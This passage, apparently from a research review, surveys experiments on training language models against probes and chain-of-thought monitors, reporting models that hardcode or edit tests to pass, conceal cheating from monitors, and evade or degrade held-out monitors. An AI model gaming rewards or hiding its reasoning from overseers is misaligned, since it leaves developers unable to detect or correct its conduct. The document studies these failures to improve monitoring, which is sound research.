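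After 360 training steps, the full system made 58% fewer unsupported claims than the original model. Most of that drop came from inserting corrections into the model's text. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and the model wrote more carefully after them, which accounted for another 35. The trained model on its own made 10% fewer unsupported claims. It made about as many claims overall as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

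Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes picked out equally good responses whichever model's activations they were run on. They had thought the probes might do worse on the trained model's activations, because training had optimised against the probes. The result comes from a single run, and it compares success rates after choosing the best of 32 responses, which would not reveal a uniform shift in the scores. But it is what we would expect from the gradient. The reward was computed from a frozen copy's activations, so encoding a response differently would not have raised it, and training put no pressure on the model to do so.

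A frozen copy can't stop a model from misleading the probe through its text. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read a frozen model, and training with it produced a model that lied in 93% of its answers. In that experiment, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth, whereas Gemma could always earn a reward honestly by admitting that it wasn't sure of a claim, which is much easier than inventing a convincing correction. Prasad and colleagues likewise conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, though they say more optimisation might change this.

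Freezing the copy also has a drawback for oversight. The copy produces the representations the original model would have had when reading the text, which may differ from those the trained model had while writing it. If the trained model learns a new way to cheat that the original would not have recognised, the frozen probe may have nothing to detect.

The monitoring probes in this experiment were held out in one sense, because their scores never entered the reward. On the trained model, at a fixed threshold, they had a precision of 0.85 and caught 56% of unsupported claims. Before training, one of them had reached an AUC of 0.94, but on claims that another model had already marked in the text. These results measure different things, so they don't show whether training weakened the probes.

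| Study | Activations the probe read | Undetected misbehaviour earned | Evasion found | Monitors outside training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Original model's | Twice what honesty did | In the text, when the detector was weak | No second detector |
| Wong and colleagues | Trained model's | As much as a correct program | In the text first, then in the activations | Probes at four other layers, three judges |
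| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy's | As much as a true correction | None | Monitoring probes, with no matching test before training |

None of the three fitted a second probe for the same property at the same layer and compared its AUC before and after training. The layer comparison comes closest, but it measured the shift in average scores rather than how well the probes still separated hacks from honest programs. None used a model with a chain of thought, so they don't show whether evasion learned from a probe would spread to written reasoning.

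### Keeping the reward away from what the probe reads

Steven Byrnes has proposed a more thorough separation, modelled on the human brain. He holds that beliefs and desires are stored in different parts of the brain and learned in different ways. In his simplified model, a thought or plan is a pattern b in the belief system. The desire system has weights v and assigns the pattern a value v·b, which is positive if the plan seems good. Prediction errors update the beliefs, and rewards update only the weights.

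An interpretability tool can then read the beliefs and influence the reward without undermining itself. Suppose a deception probe reads b and lowers the reward when it fires. The reward changes v, so the system comes to rate plans that look deceptive lower. The system's representation of deception stays the same, because only prediction errors change it. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, no gradient passes through the probe. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward also has no side effect on representations, because the weights it updates are not the weights that produce b. Held-out probes that read the beliefs should keep working for the same reason.

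Byrnes later added a qualification. Suppose the belief system already contains two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. The reward wouldn't create the second plan, but if the system happened to try it, the reward would make it more likely to do so again. The system might also reach such a plan gradually, through partial versions that each earn slightly more reward. Separating beliefs from desires therefore still leaves the problem of the systematically missed hack. Byrnes doesn't consider the human version very robust either, since people can learn habits of attention that keep an unpleasant reaction from starting while fully understanding what is going on.

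The larger obstacle is that language models have no such division. The same weights predict text, represent the world and determine what the model does, which Byrnes calls a huge difference from brains. A commenter suggested using gradient routing, which restricts the parts of a network that a given training signal can change, to apply the probe-based reward only to the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter acknowledged that such parameters may not exist in current models, and that a developer might have to build the division in from the start of training without making the model less capable.

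A frozen copy of the model achieves part of this today, because the reward can't alter what the probe reads. But the copy's beliefs stay as they were when it was made. In Byrnes's design, the model's beliefs would keep improving through prediction, and the probe would read the thoughts that actually produced the behaviour.

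## What happened to held-out monitors in experiments

In the simplest test of held-out probes, Wehner and Fritz trained a small model against one toxicity probe or ten, kept two more out of training, and fitted two new ones afterwards. A broader study from July 2026 used six monitors of two types on a coding task, training against one at a time and holding out the rest. In both studies, some held-out monitors got worse, even in runs that did not train the model against any probe.

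### Held-out probes for toxicity

Wehner and Fritz used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever wrote toxic replies. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public comments. A text classifier labelled replies toxic if they scored at least 0.5. Each probe was a linear model trained on 500 labelled replies. Its input was the average of the layer 20 activations over a reply of up to 64 tokens.

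Each preference run used the text classifier, one probe, or the average of ten probes to pick the least and most toxic of the original model's five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

| What chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC, trained-against probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
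| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Held-out and retrained probes performed worst in the run that used no probe during training. Nothing in that run rewarded the model for changing what a probe would read, so their poor performance must be a side effect of training. Compared with this control, pressure from a probe appears to have done no harm.

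In the classifier run, the retrained probes unexpectedly did worse than the held-out ones. If toxicity had simply moved to another direction in the activations, a new probe should have found it there and outperformed the old one. Part of the reason may be that the same classifier supplied both the labels and the training pairs. Training removed the replies it scored as most toxic, so those it still labeled toxic were probably closer to the borderline, and some that it now labeled non-toxic may have been toxic in ways it misses. A probe that detected toxicity correctly would then disagree with the labels more often. For a retrained probe, the labels would cause errors in training as well as testing. It would also have fewer toxic examples to learn from, about 55 in 500 replies at a toxicity rate of 11%, compared with 115 at 23%. The classifier run is therefore good evidence that a held-out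 probe can lose accuracy without any pressure on the model to hide toxicity, but weaker evidence that the model changed how it encodes toxicity.

Wehner and Fritz instead suggest that preference training on a probe's choices encourages the model to keep the features that separate chosen from rejected replies, and that training on a classifier's choices does not. But a model trained on the classifier's pairs also has to distinguish more toxic replies from less toxic ones. A simpler explanation for the probe runs' success is that the original model wrote all the replies, and the probe scored them, before training began, so encoding a reply differently could not change which one the probe had preferred. The training signal didn't depend on the activations of the model being trained, just as a reward computed on a frozen copy wouldn't. For the same reason, the high AUC with ten probes doesn't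 show that an ensemble would still work if the model could gain by encoding replies differently.

The differences may also be partly noise. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. If the AUCs come from the same 100 replies, 11 of them toxic, the AUC of 0.866 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is about as large as the gap between 0.866 and 0.938. They used one random seed and call their results noisy.

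In the supervised runs, the model learned to imitate 10,000 toxic comments while a probe in the loss penalised activations that looked toxic. This is a harder test because the gradient passes through the probe. A developer might face a similar situation when training a model to learn from unfiltered social media posts without adopting their tone. The ten probes rotated, with one active at a time. Toxicity started at 22%.

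| Penalty | Toxic replies after training | AUC, trained-against probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The first row's AUC for the training probes is a useful baseline because those probes played no part in that run. After converting AUC to d', training against one probe lowered that probe's d' by about 0.5 relative to plain fine-tuning, and that of the held-out probes by about 0.1. Training against ten probes lowered d' by about 0.3 for those ten and about 0.2 for the held-out probes. The held-out probes' drop was about a quarter as large as the trained-against probe's in the first case, and nearly two thirds as large in the second.

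That is close to what geometry predicts for probes with a cosine of 0.25, where the held-out probe's score falls by a quarter as much as the trained probe's when training uses one probe, and by about three quarters as much when it uses ten. The match may be luck, since the calculation covers average scores and not how well the scores separate toxic replies from the rest, and AUC differences of 0.01 on one seed are weak evidence. But the result looks like mild evasion specific to the trained probes. Wehner and Fritz think training mostly lowered the probe's scores while leaving toxic replies ranked above the rest. If so, lowering the threshold restores much of the accuracy.

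The training pressure was also weak. The penalty could add at most 1 to a loss of about 3.5 per token, and it left the model nearly as toxic as plain fine-tuning did. Wehner and Fritz tried penalty weights up to 1,000 times larger, but toxicity stayed between 32% and 42%. The AUCs in the table come from the lowest weight, so they show little about how a held-out probe performs under strong training pressure.

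Toxicity is easy to study because it is visible in the text. Even so, Wehner and Fritz couldn't tell whether preference training had removed toxic reasoning or had only made the replies less toxic while the reasoning remained in the activations.

### Retraining in larger models

The good results for retrained probes have held up in larger models. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers trained Qwen3-14B against deception probes at layers 20 to 35. A new probe then detected dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports similar results for reward hacking. When the gradient passed through the probe's score, the hacking stopped but the original probe got substantially worse, and refitting a linear probe restored its performance. When no gradient passed through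 the score, the original probe stayed largely reliable. These comparisons concern the original probe and its replacement, so they don't directly show how well a second probe fitted before training would have worked.

A concept can remain in the activations even when a retrained linear probe fails to detect it. In experiments on image classifiers, the same researchers found that two concept-removal methods could leave information that a quadratic probe recovered. Suppose an activation is +2 or −2 for cheating programs and +0.5 or −0.5 for honest ones, with each sign equally common. The two groups have the same average, so a linear probe does no better than guessing, but the square of the activation separates them perfectly. Wehner and Fritz fitted only linear probes, so some toxicity information may have survived their classifier run in a nonlinear form that the retrained probes missed.

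*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a cleaner example of probes getting worse when the model isn't trained against them. During reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the score of a probe frozen on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered only about half of the loss. Duan's refitted probes recovered far more after routine updates, but this result shows that a developer can't assume a new probe will undo all the damage from ordinary training.

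### Six monitors on a coding task

The July 2026 study tested whether training against one monitor damages others, including monitors of a different type. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* had used the term "feedback spillover" for how training on a model's outputs affects its written reasoning. The July study extended the idea to any pair of monitors.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in a coding environment taken from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. A program earned 1 point if it passed a single visible test, which the model could easily do by hardcoding the answer. The researchers subtracted a monitor's suspicion score s, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight λ. They wanted hacking to occur, so besides λ = 1 they tried λ = 0.5 and a schedule that raised λ from 0 to 1 during the run. A small penalty on length also favoured hardcoded answers, which are short.

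The weight λ strongly affects how far the monitor's score must fall before hacking earns more reward than honesty. In runs that stayed honest, the model levelled off at solving about 60% of problems. If honest programs draw almost no suspicion, honesty earns about 0.6 points on average, while a hack earns 1 − λs. Hacking therefore earns more only if the monitor scores the hack below 0.4 with λ = 1, or below 0.8 with λ = 0.5. For a hack that starts at 0.95, the score has to drop by more than 0.55 with λ = 1, but only by more than 0.15 with λ = 0.5.

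Four of the monitors used a language model to rate the monitored model's work from 0 to 10. Two used a weak model, Haiku 3, which had an AUC of about 0.9 on example hacks, and two used a strong one, Deepseek-chat, which had an AUC of about 0.99. In each pair, one monitor read only the output and the other also read the chain of thought. The remaining two monitors were linear probes. One was meant to detect deception in general, and the other was trained on human-written solutions and hacks for the same programming problems.

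#### Which monitors the model evaded

The researchers first measured how far the average suspicion score of the hacks fell during training, using only runs in which the model hacked more than 10% of the time at some point. The strong monitor was very hard to evade. Training against either version of the weak monitor also lowered the suspicion scores that the other version gave the hacks. This is the least surprising kind of spillover, since both versions were the same language model reading overlapping text.

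Evasion also transferred between monitor types, though less strongly. Training against language-model monitors mildly lowered the probes' scores on hacks. Training against probes sometimes lowered the language-model monitors' scores, but this seemed rarer and the error bars were wide.

To measure how closely two monitors were linked, the researchers fitted a line across runs. Its slope is the fall in the held-out monitor's score for each point lost by the trained-against monitor. In their example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 on a weak monitor goes with a fall from 0.80 to 0.789 on one of the probes, a slope of about 0.1. When the strong monitor was trained against and a weak one was held out, the slope was about 1 or more, so changes that lowered the strong monitor's score lowered the weak one's by at least about as much. But few hacks got past the strong monitor, and those that did often scored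 0.9 instead of 1.0, so any claim about what would happen if a model fooled it completely extrapolates from very small changes.

#### Which monitors got worse at telling hacks from honest work

Degradation followed a different pattern. Most monitors lost some separation even in control runs without any penalty. The researchers attributed this to the model hacking more and therefore writing different programs. After subtracting this loss, they found that training against a probe degraded all four language-model monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the weak monitors also degraded the probes. Degradation therefore spread in both directions between monitors that work very differently, although the error bars are wide and the ranking of these effects is uncertain.

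Training against a strong monitor seemed to make most of the held-out monitors better at telling hacks from honest programs. This may partly result from subtracting the change in the control run. Suppose a held-out monitor's d' falls by 0.5 in the control run and by 0.1 in a run against the strong monitor. The second run then counts as an improvement of 0.4, even though the held-out monitor got slightly worse. A strong monitor keeps the model from hacking as much, so training against it probably changes the programs less. A smaller decline is still good for a developer, but it doesn't mean that training against a strong monitor improves the others.

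Across runs, the monitors' scores on hacks tended to fall together more than their ability to separate hacks from honest programs did. The researchers take this as a sign that a held-out monitor is more likely to be evaded than degraded, though they are unsure how much weight to put on it. If they are right, an evaded monitor may still be quite useful once the developer sets a new threshold. Setting one requires some reliably labelled programs from after training, or at least enough honest ones to measure the false alarm rate.

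#### A run that made honest work look suspicious

In one run, the model was trained against the weak monitor that read the chain of thought, and it began calling its code perfect and excellent, sometimes hundreds of times. The weak monitors' scores for hacks fell to zero. The strong monitors still gave hacks high scores, but the model praised its honest programs in the same way, and they began to give those high scores too. For the strong monitor that read the chain of thought, d' fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and the AUC from 0.996 to 0.810.

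If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and the developer accepts false alarms on 5% of honest programs, an AUC of 0.810 means the monitor caught only about 35% of hacks after training, down from about 98% before. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the scores of hacks and honest programs now overlap.

The two held-out probes could no longer separate hacks from honest programs (d' was about zero) because both came to look suspicious. The researchers suggest that the model may have been thinking about reward hacking all the time, even when it wasn't doing it. Concealment could also reduce the probes to chance, but by making hacks look honest. A developer can tell the two cases apart by looking at the average score of each group.

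#### What these probes could not detect

The researchers fed text from the model in training to the original Qwen3-8B and ran the two probes on the original model's activations, both for the penalty and for the held-out checks. Every fall in a probe's score therefore comes from a change in the text. If the trained model had also learned to encode its hacks differently in its activations, that change would not have affected any score in the study.

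A probe on a frozen model is in effect another text monitor that uses the original model's activations instead of a language model's judgement. This makes the spillover between monitor types easier to understand. All six monitors took the model's writing as input, so a model that changed its writing to pass one also changed the input to the others. The results are directly relevant to a developer who runs probes on a frozen copy, but they leave the central question open for probes that read the trained model itself.

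The sample was small as well. The researchers trained one starting model a few dozen times in one environment, and they warn against putting much confidence in any single correlation. There were perhaps five runs for each of the six monitors and the control, and the main averages leave out runs with little hacking. In some cases, a monitor held up better when the researchers trained against it than when they trained against another, and they could not explain why. They also say they could not have predicted whether training against a probe would help or harm the language-model monitors.

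The monitors that degraded tended to do so gradually, so a developer who checks the held-out monitors a few times during a run has a better chance of noticing than one who waits until the end. But Anthropic warns that repeated adjustments in response to these checks can act much like training on the monitors.

### Studies that set out to produce evasion

In the experiments discussed so far, evasion was a by-product of training for something else. Two other studies tried to induce it deliberately. *Neural Chameleons* reports, as a proof of concept, that a model trained to evade monitors also evaded activation monitors it had never encountered. *Out of Context Obfuscation* reports that a model that knew facts about a monitor could evade probes only if researchers had also taught it a concrete strategy and given it a strong incentive.

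The first result shows that some settings of a language model's weights defeat unseen probes and that training can reach them, so activations are not too rigid for evasion to generalise. But the researchers aimed for that outcome. A developer who penalises a coding model for suspicious programs also rewards many other changes, including honest solutions, a different writing style and a small shift away from one probe. Whether training produces general concealment depends on how easy it is to find compared with these alternatives, and an experiment that makes evasion the goal doesn't measure that.

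The second result suggests that current models are less likely to evade monitors, since the effect collapsed without either the strategy or the incentive. It doesn't rule out a model learning a strategy by itself. Training against a probe gives the model an incentive, and exploration during reinforcement learning might lead it to a strategy.

### Which explanation fits each result

Most of the apparent disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in what they held out and which activations their probes read.

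| Experiment | Trained against | Held out | What failed | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz, preference training | Text classifier | Two probes | Held-out and retrained probes lost accuracy | Side effect of training, perhaps including poorer labels |
| Wehner and Fritz, supervised training | One or ten probes, in the loss | Two probes | All lost a little, the trained-against ones most | Mild probe-specific evasion |
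| July 2026 coding study | Each of six monitors in turn | The other five | Similar monitors evaded, some of the other type degraded | Changed text |
| Wong and colleagues, judge runs | One language model | Three language models | All three lost accuracy | Changed text and shared weaknesses |
| Wong and colleagues, probe runs | One probe, in the reward | Probes at four other layers | Scores shifted at one nearby layer | Probe-specific evasion |

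The strongest evidence that evasion spreads between monitors comes from the judge runs, in which three held-out judges lost about a third of their accuracy. The confidence intervals are wide because the comparison covers only three runs. For the judge whose accuracy fell by 30%, the interval is 12% to 48%, but none of the intervals includes zero.

Overlapping features explain this fairly well. All the judges used the same prompt and read the same programs. In runs against the judge, 29% of hacks had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. The judge missed hacks with such explanations slightly more often, although each feature of the text correlated only weakly with its mistakes. A style that misleads one language model can easily mislead another with the same instructions, even if the model writing the programs has no general tendency to hide its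 hacks.

Strong monitors held up better in both sets of experiments. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy when the model trained against them, even though all the judges had scored about equally on a fixed test before training. In the July study, the strong monitor also started with a higher AUC, so the effect of ability can't be separated from that of initial accuracy. Letting a judge reason before scoring was less reliable, since it helped one of the judges Wong and colleagues tested and harmed the other.

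How much these results show depends on the number of training runs. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on an adapted version of the July study's coding environment. In three runs that used the same monitor and differed only in seed, hacks ended up making up 9%, 13% and 93% of programs. The typical score from the monitor being trained against was zero in all three. They point out that with three runs per monitor, the p-value would still be 0.1 even if every run with one monitor ended in hacking and no run with another did. By that standard, Wehner and Fritz's single seed can't establish that probe-guided training preserves detection better than classifier-guided training, and most of the pairwise results in the July study are suggestive at best.

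Zhou and Tao also had a probe fail for a simpler reason, which was that their code read the activations at the wrong position. They had tested the probe at the end of the program, where it reached an AUC of 0.775, but during training the code read the activations later, after an added question about whether the model had been truthful. There the probe's output was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, and all three runs ended in hacking. A held-out probe with this fault would pass every program, and researchers could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide its hacking. Running the probe on known hacks before training, at the exact position where it will later be used, would expose the fault.

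None of these results has all the features that would point to general concealment. The studies that measured spillover between monitors didn't check whether it persisted on a task outside the penalised training. In the July study, monitors of both types failed together, but they all received the same altered text, and the strong language models still scored the hacks as suspicious. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, where a probe read the trained model's own activations, the shift stayed near the layer under pressure.

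## What training against chain-of-thought monitors has shown

The worry that models learn to conceal misbehaviour in general comes mostly from experiments on written reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating can stop writing about it but continue to cheat. Later studies found that models can also leave such reasoning out on tasks outside the penalised training. Few of these studies tested a monitor kept out of training, so they provide less evidence about held-out monitors than about new tasks.

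### A penalty for thinking about cheating

Baker and colleagues first used a monitor without training the model against it. While OpenAI trained its most advanced model of the time on coding tasks, GPT-4o checked its work for cheating. The model being trained had found two ways to avoid running the tests, and both worked on nearly every task. A monitor that read the chain of thought as well as the actions caught 95% of these cheats, while one that read only the actions and outputs caught 60%. Cheating is easier to see in the reasoning than in the code, which makes it tempting to train on the reasoning.

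For the penalty experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model to make failing tests pass in a small codebase. The prompt told the model not to edit the tests, but nothing stopped it. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as the model had left them but failed once the originals were restored. The monitor, GPT-4o, read only the chain of thought this time. When the reward depended on the tests alone, cheating rose steadily, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost all of it, because the model wrote openly about what it was going to do.

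In a second run, the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the first model, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI concluded that penalising "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most misbehaviour and makes models hide their intent.

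Baker and colleagues also tried the monitor as a filter. A model wrote up to 32 solutions to a problem, and the filter kept the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model did better under this filter than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often. From about a quarter of the way through training, more and more of the penalised model's cheating passed the filter, while the rate for the unpenalised model stayed low. Midway through training, however, the unpenalised model often wrote no solution that the monitor accepted in 32 attempts. A developer would probably still prefer no answer to a cheat that looks honest, and the filter could withhold the unpenalised model's cheats only because the monitor had not been used to train it.

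The same GPT-4o monitor supplied the penalty and measured detection, so the near-zero detection rate is for a monitor the model was trained against. The experiment doesn't show whether another language model reading the same reasoning would have caught the cheating. Restoring the original tests, a check outside the reward, kept working. A monitor that read the model's edits would probably have worked too, since Baker and colleagues think such simple cheats escaped detection only because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions.

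Running a second monitor on the same reasoning would also have helped explain the failure. Baker and colleagues distinguish between reasoning that leaves out the relevant information and reasoning that contains it in a form the monitor can't interpret. If a second monitor succeeds where the first fails, the reasoning must contain the information, but if every monitor fails, either explanation is still possible.

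### Unseen tasks and unseen monitors

A model might conceal its cheating on a new task from the monitor it was trained against, or on a familiar task from a monitor it wasn't trained against. Only the second result would show directly that a held-out monitor can fail. The first is relevant because concealment that carries over to new tasks is a greater threat than a trick that works on only one kind of problem.

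A study from May 2026 tested new tasks. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that came with extra information. The system prompt told the models to ignore this information, but the reward favoured using it. There were four tasks:

- **Leaked scores:** general-knowledge questions came with a grader's scores, which favoured a wrong answer.
- **Agreement:** the user stated a belief, and agreeing with it earned the reward.
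- **Code selection:** an incorrect function passed a leaked set of tests, and choosing it earned the reward.
- **Moral choices:** a morally corrupt option benefited the user, and choosing it earned the reward.

In each run the researchers trained on three of these tasks, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and tested on the fourth. They also tested every model on medical questions in which the user held a false and dangerous belief. During training, an overseer language model penalized the model being trained when it revealed that it was using the forbidden information. The overseer read the chain of thought in some runs and a summary written afterwards for the user in others.

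When the penalty applied to the chain of thought, the models hacked at nearly the maximum rate on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened on the left-out task and on the medical questions. But the published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs, so they are evidence that concealment can carry over to a new task, not of how often it does.

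The extra information always appeared between the same formatting markers, so a model could have learned a rule about the markers instead of one about hacking. To check, the researchers rewrote the test questions to give the information in ordinary prose. Concealment in Qwen3-8B still carried over when the left-out task was code selection or leaked scores, though less strongly. It did not carry over to the agreement task, and the results diverged for moral choices. In at least some cases, then, the models had learned something about the content of the questions, but the formatting accounted for part of the effect.

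The extra information in these tasks also gave away the rewarded answer, so a model did no worse if it left the hack out of its reasoning. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the artificial questions and the use of a single model family. Earlier work had found that models obfuscate less often when they need the chain of thought to misbehave, so a coding model that has to plan a complicated hack in writing might find it much harder to hide.

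The runs that penalised only the summary come closer to testing a held-out monitor, because no monitor scored the chain of thought during training. The models again hacked on the left-out task and the medical questions without revealing it in their reasoning.

### How pressure on outputs reaches the reasoning

Many developers train only on outputs in the hope of leaving the reasoning alone. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two mechanisms by which this can fail. Let x be the prompt, z the chain of thought and o the output. The model writes z with probability π(z|x) and then o with probability π(o|x,z). If a monitor gives the output a penalty P(o), the penalty contributes two terms to the policy gradient:

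−E[P(o) · ∇ log π(z|x)] − E[P(o) · ∇ log π(o|x,z)]

The first term trains the reasoning using the monitor's penalty on the output. Safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking outputs, so training reinforces it. The researchers call this conditional feedback spillover. The second term adjusts only how the model writes its output, but the same weights also produce the reasoning, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may make all its text look safe. They call this parametric feedback spillover.

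Suppose the coding model mentions hardcoding in half of its chains of thought. Its output mentions hardcoding 60% of the time when the chain of thought does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If each output that mentions hardcoding receives a 1-point penalty, the average penalty is 0.6 points when the chain of thought mentions it and 0.1 points when it doesn't. Training therefore favours chains of thought that leave out hardcoding by half a point on average, even though no monitor read them.

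Each mechanism suggests a remedy. "Reward targeting" deletes the first term, so the output penalty no longer rewards or punishes the reasoning. "Mind and face" uses separate models for the reasoning and the output, so the penalty changes different weights from those that produce the reasoning.

The researchers tried these remedies in three settings and averaged ten runs for each result. In the first, Qwen3-8B had to submit the answer to a puzzle through a script. The correct answer was random, so the only reliable way to get it was to read the script that checked it. When the researchers penalised the model for mentioning this in its output, it still submitted the correct answer nearly every time, which shows that it was still reading the script, but its chain of thought mentioned doing so less often. Using both remedies together removed the spillover and kept the reward high.

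In the second setting, Qwen3-4B received a question's randomised answer as a hint, and the monitor penalised outputs that mentioned the hint. The model again disclosed less in its chain of thought but kept using the hint. Each remedy alone kept the use of the hint visible in the chain of thought but lowered the reward, and both together brought the reward close to zero. According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve on regular training in both monitorability and performance, but they did so in only two of the three settings.

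The third setting shows how a monitor can stop flagging a behaviour without the model concealing anything. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and it was penalised if its output contained the fully expanded derivative. The expanded derivative also disappeared from its chain of thought. When a reader objected that this wasn't obfuscation, one of the researchers agreed. The penalty was for writing the expression, and the model had stopped doing so.

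In the first two settings, a chain-of-thought monitor that was not used in training lost some of its ability to detect ongoing misbehaviour. This is the most direct evidence from written reasoning that a held-out monitor can fail. But the held-out monitor applied the same test as the training penalty, just to an earlier part of the model's text. The experiments did not include a monitor with different instructions or a different underlying model.

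Rohin Shah raised two further caveats about an earlier version of the work, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025). He said that the hack was easy and probably required little or no reasoning, and that the model could have learned tricks specific to the only task tested. The May 2026 results on new tasks weaken the second objection but not the first.

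### Uninformative reasoning without a monitor

If the chain of thought contains no information about a hack, no monitor that reads it can help, whether or not the developer kept that monitor out of training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turn this into a formal limit. Let Y be the property that the monitor looks for, and let δ be the extra accuracy that an ideal monitor gains from reading the chain of thought Z as well as the prompt X. They prove that

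0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information, which measures how much information the chain of thought adds about Y beyond the prompt. The gain is at most 20 percentage points at 0.02 nats and at most 10 at 0.005 nats. A real monitor usually does worse than the ideal one because it may misjudge what output the reasoning will lead to or whether that output counts as a hack. A held-out monitor may make fewer of these mistakes, but the same limit applies to it.

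Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, the reward depended on two visible tests, and a hidden third test identified programs written only to pass those two. In the maths task, any negative answer earned the reward, and the prompt hinted at this. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and earned the reward if the result compiled, even if it meant nothing. The monitor was another Qwen model that read the prompt and the chain of thought. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything, which equals the share of outputs that aren't hacks.

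| Task | Reward | Hacking rate | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy if it flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Coding | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Maths | Task only | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| Maths | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Lean | Task only | 85.1% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The coding results resemble those of Baker and colleagues. The monitor caught at least 92% of hacks without a penalty, but with one it did about as well as a monitor that flags nothing. In maths, the monitor caught only about a third of hacks even without the penalty, and between 3% and 7% with it.

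The Lean results are harder to interpret. The monitor's accuracy was low before the researchers added any penalty, and the further drop from 16.0% to 0.8% may mostly reflect the higher hacking rate, which left fewer honest outputs for the monitor to classify correctly.

Anwar and colleagues conclude from the maths and Lean runs that obfuscation can arise without any pressure on the chain of thought. The completions they inspected support this, since the reasoning looked genuine and included correct steps before the output exploited the loophole. But a fall in the monitor's accuracy is weak evidence on its own. When they repeated the Lean experiment on Gemma-4-12B with only the task reward, hacking rose from 5.6% to 83.2% and the monitor's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.1%. Accuracy would have fallen about as much if the monitor could never recognise these hacks, because they became so much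 more common. The reasoning might have revealed little about the hacks from the start.

Ordinary features of training may also make reasoning less open. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to exploit them anyway. The reasoning matched what the model did in a run without a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, but not in a run with one. One possible reason is that the original model would rarely write down a plan to break the rules, so the penalty discourages writing one. Two runs are too few to establish this.

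Training can also encourage informative reasoning, even under pressure from a monitor. Anwar and colleagues added a reward for outputs that were easier to predict from the model's own reasoning than from the reasoning in its other attempts at the same problem. This required no labels for hacking. With the monitor penalty still in place, monitor accuracy ended at 88.9% in coding, 94.3% in maths and 51.2% in Lean, and hacking fell to 11.9%, 1.3% and 25.8% respectively. However, the model's own probabilities determine the reward, so reasoning that only the model could interpret would also earn it. The method also helped less in a test that rewarded models for misleading the monitor.

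The researchers also replaced the Qwen monitor with a Llama model. The coding results were similar. In maths, they first rewrote the monitor's instructions, which cut its false-alarm rate from 53.1% to 13.4%. Two of the three runs ended with little hacking and high monitor accuracy, but in the third the model hacked nearly all the time and the monitor missed it. This shows that the outcome depends on the monitor and partly on chance. But the Llama monitor's verdicts were part of the reward, so it wasn't a held-out monitor. Running it on models trained against the Qwen monitor would have tested whether those models could evade it too.

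### When the penalty conflicts with the task

Pressure on the chain of thought damages monitoring in some experiments and leaves it intact in others. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict which will happen. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the computation that the model has to carry out, while the reward on the reasoning shapes the words it uses. The two can relate in three ways:

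- **In conflict:** text that scores well can't describe the computation that the output reward requires.
- **Orthogonal:** some text both scores well and describes the computation accurately.
- **Aligned:** writing text that scores well also makes the model compute a better answer.

The framework predicts that monitoring gets worse only when the reward on the chain of thought conflicts with the reward on the task. Rewarding the coding model for writing its chain of thought in capital letters is orthogonal to the task reward, because the model can still state its plan to cheat. Penalizing it for mentioning cheating conflicts with a task reward that it can earn only by cheating.

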